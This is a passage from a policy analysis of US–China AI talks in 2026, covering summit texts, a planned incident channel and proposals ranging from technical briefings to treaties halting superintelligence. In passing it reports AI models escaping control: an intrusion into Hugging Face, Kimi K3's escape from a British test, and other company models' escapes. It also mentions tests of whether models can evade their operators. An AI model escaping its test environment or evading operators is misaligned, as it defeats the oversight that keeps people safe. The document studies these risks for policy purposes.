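The next agreement came eighteen months later, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda for the talks. At the time, the US government mainly wanted to keep the strongest models away from criminals and terrorists.

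The first exchange took place in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it on the 21st as part of wider consultations on trade. Three days later, China's commerce ministry said that He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks, and Bessent had headed the two sides. The ministry called it the first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. It was not the first overall, because the two governments had already met in Geneva in 2024.

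The same round of talks dealt with tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and a longer trade truce, which left less time for AI. A person involved on the Chinese side said that the schedule had been very tight and that the two countries would take up specific questions in November. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian reported the remark in a commentary on what the November talks should cover (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

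Xiao Qian's complaint about a gap between expertise and authority applies to both rounds. The Americans in Geneva understood the technology but probably had no power to bargain over chips. He Lifeng and Bessent can bargain over most things and report directly to their presidents, but they need others to explain what a frontier model does. With AI in the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the discussion of AI safety.

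Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents related to national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The incident channel the presidents announced that week therefore seems to have started as an American idea.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later Xi stood next to Trump and said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

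Trump sounds friendlier in Xinhua's summary of the talks than in his own post. In the summary, Xi proposes that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI, prevent its misuse together, and play to their own strengths instead of guarding against each other. Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. He may have been more open in private, or Chinese officials may have picked the sentences they liked best.

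The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China published its own list of outcomes the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and their wording is so similar that officials had probably negotiated it. In both, the two countries have a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. Neither passage mentions loss of control, testing or slowing down.

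The passages differ in three ways. The next exchange would take place "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. The White House wrote that the countries had already established the dialogue, while China wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The dialogue is named the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text.

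"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, because he dislikes the word "artificial". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use it, but China's own texts suggest otherwise. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout its passage on the dialogue, and Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting two months later uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" only where Trump is speaking.

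The disagreement over the name matters less than the confusion it could cause. The American term, *superintelligence*, covers even customer service chatbots, but researchers use it for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, which many of them fear nobody could control. A reader who knew only the researchers' meaning might think the two governments had begun negotiating over the most dangerous systems.

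AI was not the main subject of the summit either. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight outcomes, and the first four concern the overall relationship, the hosting of two international summits, Iran, and the two countries' alliance in the Second World War. China still called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

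### Shenzhen, 19 November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the third summit. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

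Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the 19th. In Xinhua's summary, AI takes up one sentence of Xi's remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely, guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but this was not a joint commitment. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, though the summary doesn't mention whether it will cover AI.

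In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But within about a day, at the White House on 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* quotes Trump as saying that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

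Bessent was more specific in an interview with the television channel CNBC on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

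These are different promises. A drone can't choose its own target if a person has to take part in every military decision. But if a person only has to take part in launching a major operation, a general could approve an attack and leave software to pick all the targets. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima.

If Xi agreed to any of these versions, the presidents extended the principle from nuclear weapons to a much wider range of military action. That would be an important change, but little evidence confirms it. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention military AI, and Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Xi may well have agreed in conversation,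 but without a text, Chinese and American officers have no common rule to follow, and neither country can accuse the other of breaking one.

### The November exchange and the incident channel

It isn't certain that the exchange planned for November took place. Wallstreetcn reports that a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she said to ask the Chinese department in charge. The talks were still to come on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

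He Lifeng attended the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent also made the trip, so they could have held the exchange there. However, Reuters' account of Bessent's interview describes what the presidents agreed and mentions no separate session on AI. China did disclose another meeting between the two governments when its commerce ministry announced, on the day of the summit, that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A meeting on AI may have happened without an announcement, or the governments may have postponed it.

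Public evidence suggests that the incident channel is a plan, not a working system. In November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found that by mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

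The two sides may not have the same incidents in mind. Bessent's September proposal concerned national security, while the Yuyuan Tantian commentary is about models that escape or get out of control. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the Chinese description better, because the victim was another American company. Kimi K3 escaped from a British test, so Beijing might have seen no reason to alert Washington.

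Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle these questions. It proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and what behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what would happen to a country that failed to report. It also wanted China to take a full part in discussions of AI and other countries to have a greater say.

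The call for consequences is surprisingly strict for a commentator so close to the Chinese state, because China would also have to report its own companies' failures. But an account linked to the state broadcaster can suggest an idea that Chinese negotiators never raise.

The convention that followed Chernobyl specifies what a country must report and to whom. The United States and China seem to have no comparable agreement for AI incidents, and a government can only pass on what its companies tell it.

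A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. The two militaries have agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent: Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Beijing might find it easier to take a call about a runaway model than about a balloon, since neither government would have intended the incident. But if the model had damaged something important, each side might suspect an attack.

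### Where Washington held back

In 2024 Washington asked for talks about safety, while Beijing complained about chips and declined to endorse the Seoul document. By September 2026 the two had switched positions, at least in public. Two days before the White House summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Trump's case for unrestricted development with Xi's apparent openness to setting boundaries.

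Xi's position was easy to take, though, because promising to keep AI under human control did not commit China to delaying any model or doing without any chip. It also let Beijing look responsible while asking Washington to loosen its chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests that week. Bessent made the most practical proposals of the autumn, on alerts and testing methods. The Trump administration was therefore reluctant to accept rules but willing to exchange information, while Beijing was happy to talk about rules in general terms.

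The difference still matters for the argument that Beijing needs persuading. In the simple game, Trump's post gave Beijing reason to assume a lower chance of American restraint, however much Chinese leaders feared a catastrophe. His claim that China agreed with him is also awkward for Beijing, because if he believed it, Chinese leaders had not convinced him that they wanted any limits.

### The United Nations, the G20 and China's own organisation

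The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the day before the presidents met in Washington. Amodei asked governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Altman wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Pakistan's foreign minister supported human control of AI, but Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The United States and China each have a veto in the council, so it can't impose rules on either.

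China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, including Pakistan. No major Western democracy has joined. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies don't dominate it. That aim is reasonable, and many governments care about it more than runaway AI. But the organisation can't give Beijing any assurance about American conduct because the United States isn't a member, and countries are unlikely to agree on limits there because its purpose is to spread the technology.

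Both countries belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants G20 members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact's wording on human control would probably suit Xi, who has used much the same phrase all year. Trump's objection to global schemes could be harder to overcome, and G20 declarations are not binding.

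### What restraint has followed

Neither government has publicly delayed a model or capped a training run because of these talks. The American companies that slowed down in 2026 had other reasons, including their own models' escapes, and OpenAI had already slowed down before Trump and Xi met in September. Moonshot limited its new model's hacking skills a month after that summit, but no public evidence connects that decision to the talks. The chip limits that Washington announced in the week of the Shenzhen summit restrain China, not the United States.

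Analysts disagree about how much this matters. After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote that long-term prospects for AI cooperation were promising because the leaders had moved the subject into a more pragmatic setting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in September, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. After talking to people in both countries, Yuyuan Tantian was more optimistic than it had been a few months earlier. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told it that Washington might move slowly but California could go first and build some trust.

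Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very hard. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips. He thought quick results on easy subjects could build trust.

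Kreps's view fits the record better so far. Bessent and He have not yet said publicly what they mean by an AI incident, while the missile negotiators knew which weapons they were there to limit and could count them by satellite. The hopeful analysts can still point out that the missile talks also began without an agreed limit, and that the treaty came four years after Washington and Moscow announced the talks.

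Chen's advice to start with easy subjects also has a drawback when the same officials handle everything. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027, and AI will have to compete with both for their attention.

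## Proposals for what to tell Beijing, who should say it and what to offer

The official talks have given Washington a regular chance to raise AI with Beijing, but people who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about how to use that chance. Some would only explain what has gone wrong at American companies. Others want a treaty that stops both countries from training stronger models, and a few would consider selling China better chips in return for cooperation.

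The table compares the main proposals. Its numbers refer to the four steps of the argument for persuading Beijing: (1) Beijing believes in the danger, (2) what it wants changes, (3) it is confident that Washington will hold back too, and (4) each side has ways to check on the other.

| Idea | Steps | What it asks of Beijing | What it costs Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the evidence | 1 | Attention | Embarrassment for American companies |
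| AI safety in parallel | 1, 4 | An account of its safeguards | Some safety know-how |
| Narrow talks on testing | 1, 4 | Its methods for testing extreme risks | Some testing methods |
| Five deliverables on pacing | 1, 3, 4 | Talks about slowing down | Talks about slowing down |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | 3, 4 | Limits on training, with inspectors | The same limits, and its lead |
| Chips for safety | 2 | Rules it might otherwise refuse | Part of its lead in computing power |
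| Appeal to the Party's survival | 1, 2 | Attention to its own interests | A promise not to use AI against Party rule |
| Restraint at home first | 3 | Nothing at first | Time, and perhaps part of its lead |

### Showing the evidence

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks honesty could do a lot to influence China. The Center for American Progress quotes her advice to "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it". A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Toner (2026) called it a turning point. She considers it the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of AI could look like.

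The Center for American Progress proposes turning this advice into a technical briefing. American officials would explain the intrusion to their Chinese counterparts, answer questions, and then ask directly whether China is open to ways of slowing AI development. The officials would make no demands in the briefing, and Chinese laboratories could check parts of it by running similar tests.

Beijing could accept all the facts and still draw a different conclusion. Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity think tank, took the intrusion as a sign that Chinese models are better than American ones at cyber defence, according to ChinaTalk. Officials who can question the investigators are less likely to settle for that conclusion than people who see only headlines, particularly if the briefing also covers Kimi K3's escape from a British test. The second half of Toner's advice is harder to follow. Washington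 keeps its framework for reviewing new models secret, so American officials could describe the accident in detail but say little about the government's response. Chinese officials might then wonder how frightened the Americans really are.

It also matters who gives the warning. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who likened Anthropic's control of AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb, wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. Zhang quotes him as saying he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. To him, a warning from either company would probably sound like an argument for keeping AI under American control. The outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research have less to gain.

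Chinese scientists may be even more convincing. Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. A Chinese official who distrusts Anthropic can therefore get much the same warning from the Shanghai laboratory.

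The Chinese delegation also needs someone with enough authority to act on the message. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva turned the discussion to politics and trade. They mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Cai could have taken the message straight to Xi, but he would have needed an engineer to help him judge it.

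### Awareness without bargaining

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks between them would help both do this better and let each see what the other is doing. They could cover new threats and ways to test whether a model can design pathogens or evade its operators. China could in turn explain how it registers and tests models, a system that Sheehan thinks hasn't dramatically slowed Chinese companies.

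He doesn't expect either side to trust the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans can't simply believe them. But a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. That gives Washington some evidence of what Beijing might do, but doesn't guarantee it.

Singer would limit the official talks to the most extreme risks and start with how to test for them. Carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it, but AI developers have few standard tests. Developers can also update a model after release, and users may discover new abilities in it. The two countries could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

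MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a similar list: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open-source AI. They don't list loss of control separately, although they would discuss techniques for containing models. That makes the list easier for both governments to accept, but it could leave the central danger for later.

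Safety in parallel doesn't stop the race, and could make racing more attractive. In the simple game, suppose shared methods cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20% if one side races, and from 50% to 30% if both do. Two racing governments would then get 42 each instead of 30. But racing would now be the better choice whatever the rival did, so they would lose any chance of getting 70 each by holding back together. Sharing methods is still worthwhile if that chance was small, and Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He admits that his approach may not be enough if the technology moves quickly.

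### Five deliverables on pacing

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to address the speed of AI development directly. It proposed five results:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down.
3. A regular working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions to pace development.
4. A declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment and control.
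5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risks of losing control.

The presidents agreed to an incident channel and a regular dialogue, which correspond to the first result and part of the third. Bessent wanted the channel for a more modest purpose. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Neither government has publicly defined the threats that would justify a slowdown.

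That definition would probably do the most to make later restraint possible. The Center for American Progress would start with a narrow one and expand it over time. Xiao's suggestions for it include categories of critical infrastructure that both sides would protect and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For emergencies, Xiao would begin with named contacts in the relevant agencies and build up to a fuller crisis system.

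The fourth result might be worth having even if only one side kept to it. If American companies published their best methods for controlling models and Chinese companies used them, Americans would face less danger from Chinese models and might also benefit from safer Chinese open-weight releases.

The two governments could deliver all five results without delaying any model, and a working group on pacing might meet for years while companies train their next systems. But Washington and Moscow also had to agree on what they were counting before they could limit missiles. If Washington and Beijing agreed in advance on how to describe a specific danger, each could cite that wording when a model posed it.

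### Treaties that would stop development

Some advocates want that agreed line to trigger a binding limit. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed a conditional treaty, under which development would continue until models came too close to threatening the world. A network of national AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would decide when models had reached that point. This avoids an argument about when dangerous AI will arrive, but the institutes would have to announce the danger just when their governments most wanted to continue.

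The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop much earlier. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would ban new training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴, or four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

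To enforce the limits, the two governments would track specialised AI chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same number of operations.

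These rules would give each government a reason to expect restraint from the other and a way to check it, but both would first have to fear superintelligence enough to sign. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist, and that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. But they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that leaders will need a prepared text if they become alarmed. That is a reasonable case for drafting a treaty now, since early preparation has helped before. The Soviet Union could agree to limit missile defences partly because scientists had already worked out the idea.

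Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, raised a different problem in a debate with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. An inspector can tell a nuclear weapon from a power station, but the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work, so a treaty can't easily define the uses it forbids. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations instead of judging uses, but they would also ban many harmless models.

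### Chips for safety

Mallaby, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the American chip controls in January 2023 but has since changed his mind. In May 2026 he told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations about AI during an eight-day book tour of China. People brought up safety without his asking, which surprised him because friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect that nobody in China cared about it. His Chinese translator warned him that this was a conversation among the elite, and that the Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

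Mallaby wants a joint strategy to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists. Both governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow powerful open-weight models. He thinks other countries would have to follow, because none can supply all of its own AI technology. If Beijing needed a "sweetener", he would consider loosening or removing the chip controls, but only in return for something. He thinks the controls have left China only six months behind.

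The offer addresses the second step, what Beijing wants. If Beijing sees little value in a joint slowdown because it expects to stay in second place, better chips could partly compensate for that.

Sheehan would walk away from the talks if chips were all that Chinese officials wanted. Making AI safe is a hard problem that keeps changing, and he doesn't think a government will solve it as a half-hearted favour to another country. Singer thinks Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety in 2026, as it did in 2024. He argues that managing extreme risks is in both countries' interest, which suggests that neither should need a concession in return.

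Their case is strong for safety research, because a laboratory that tests its models only to please a foreign government has little reason to look for problems. It is weaker for limits that outsiders can see, such as destroying missiles, which works even if a country does it reluctantly. Mallaby's proposed ban on open-weight models is closer to this second kind, because everyone would know if a Chinese company published one. But China could start releasing models again at any time, and the United States couldn't take back chips it had already delivered. The ban also wouldn't slow down training inside companies.

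Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, proposes the opposite approach. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing won't accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He would pair narrow safety talks with much tighter chip controls, which he estimates could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits of its own. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he told Mallaby that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large American lead.

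China's nuclear history doesn't support this prediction well. Many Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for the stronger side to lock in its lead, and Moscow accepted limits on missile defence only when it was close to parity. A wider gap might therefore make Beijing hurry instead of negotiate. According to Domino Theory, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder.

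Both sides of this dispute assume that chips give Washington considerable influence over Beijing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that this influence will last, because smugglers evade the controls and developers learn to do more with less computing power. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Beijing would rather accept weaker Chinese chips for a while than depend on American ones permanently. But McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and Chinese developers say they need more. Washington probably has leverage now, but it will probably have less each year as Huawei improves.

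Neither government is currently discussing such a trade in public. American and Chinese officials kept chip controls out of their AI discussion in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xiao had asked both governments not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

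### Appealing to the Party's survival

The Center for American Progress thinks a warning about rogue AI could interest Beijing because even a Chinese leader who cares little about humanity in general may care whether the Communist Party stays in power.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Washington should reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to destabilise Party rule. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Party's existence, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or put their resources behind a single national AI company. Brundage and Werner also think China could build an enormous data centre much faster than the United States could.

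The two messages are compatible, but an American official would have to deliver them carefully. A Chinese listener who remembers only that AI could end Party rule may conclude that China needs a stronger AI of its own. Beijing will also find the reassurance hard to believe while prominent American companies argue that democracies must get powerful AI first.

The Party's interest in its own survival also doesn't protect anyone else. Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict models like Mythos inside China because they could destabilise its internet. But he told The Wire China that Beijing might still let Chinese companies export open-weight versions that would disrupt Western networks. Beijing has a stronger reason to prevent a runaway Chinese model, which would probably reach Chinese systems first.

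### Restraint at home first

Washington could also act before asking Beijing for anything, as Chinese commentators have demanded. The sacrifice involved could make this a credible signal that Washington would hold back.

Time is the most obvious thing for Washington to sacrifice, but the American lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up nearly a quarter of the lead if every American developer joined in and Chinese companies carried on. Even a short pause would therefore be a real sacrifice, and one of more than about six months would put the Chinese company ahead. Beijing might also see an American pause as weakness, as Chinese respondents saw the American concession in Kertzer's survey experiment.

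Some forms of restraint are less risky. Washington could publish its framework for reviewing models to show Beijing which American releases it had delayed and why. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix flaws in open-source software used worldwide. This would show some goodwill and protect Americans too, but it would prove less about American willingness to slow down, because a government determined to win the race could easily afford it.

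### What a safety lesson gives away

Explaining how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan suggests, as a rough guide, that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

McGuire says that AI models are doubling in capability every four months, which allows a rough estimate of that bargain. At that rate, a 2% improvement equals about three and a half days of progress. Ten such techniques together would make a model about 22% more capable, or about five weeks of progress. If each also cut the risk of an accident by a quarter, and their effects didn't overlap, ten would remove about 94% of the risk. Real techniques would overlap, but the exchange still looks favourable.

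A technique that adds only 2% to a model's general ability might still add far more to its knowledge of viruses, so Singer would bar both sides from sharing specialist biological knowledge or the methods they use to make models reveal sensitive data. He wants the US government to consult AI companies, which know best what a conversation might reveal, but to remember that they have their own interests. When even a careful technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss general approaches to testing instead.

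The Center for American Progress argues that better alignment gives no country a lasting competitive advantage. But a model that does what its operators want is also more useful to an army or a secret police force, so sharing alignment methods would make it easier for a government to use AI deliberately against others, even though it would make an accident less likely.

### Pretended concern

A government that wanted to win the AI race could warn of catastrophe to persuade its rival to slow down. McGuire suspects China of using safety talks to get technology, and Chinese commentators suspect American companies of using safety warnings to stay ahead.

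Beijing's temptation to feign concern depends on how much it would gain. If Washington offered chips for safety commitments, Beijing would benefit from sounding worried whether or not it was. Under Sheehan's plan it would gain much less, because neither side slows down or gives up anything valuable in response to what the other says. The technical conversations he proposes would also expose an official who had only memorised a few phrases, but not a government that had excellent safety researchers and intended to ignore them.

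Once the two sides begin to discuss real limits, they can protect themselves by moving in small steps. For example, each could pause one training run of similar size for a month, and resume if the other side didn't pause its own. A government that was deceived would lose a month instead of its whole lead. But it would still need a way to know that the other side's run had stopped, and at present it would have to rely on spies or the company's word.

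### Enforcement without independent regulators

Even if China's leaders signed a treaty sincerely, Chinese institutions might not carry it out. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most powerful models for 20 years. The plan relies on national regulators that are reasonably independent of politicians and can stop training, withdraw licences and break up companies. China has no such regulators.

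Its regulators can be very powerful when the leadership supports them. In 2020 they stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares at the last minute, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticised financial regulation. The same dependence means that a regulator couldn't enforce a treaty against the leadership's wishes. (American regulators may not be much freer in this field, since the administration itself decides which models to hold back.)

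Local officials might also protect a successful AI company in their city from inspectors, because they gain from growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. That changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

A treaty could require central inspections and technical competence instead of independent regulators. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators answer to the Party but work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty would rely less on Chinese officials if foreign inspectors worked in the data centres. But this would also give American experts a close look at China's most valuable computers, and that kind of monitoring led Li Yuhua to compare a joint slowdown to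 the Hongmen banquet.
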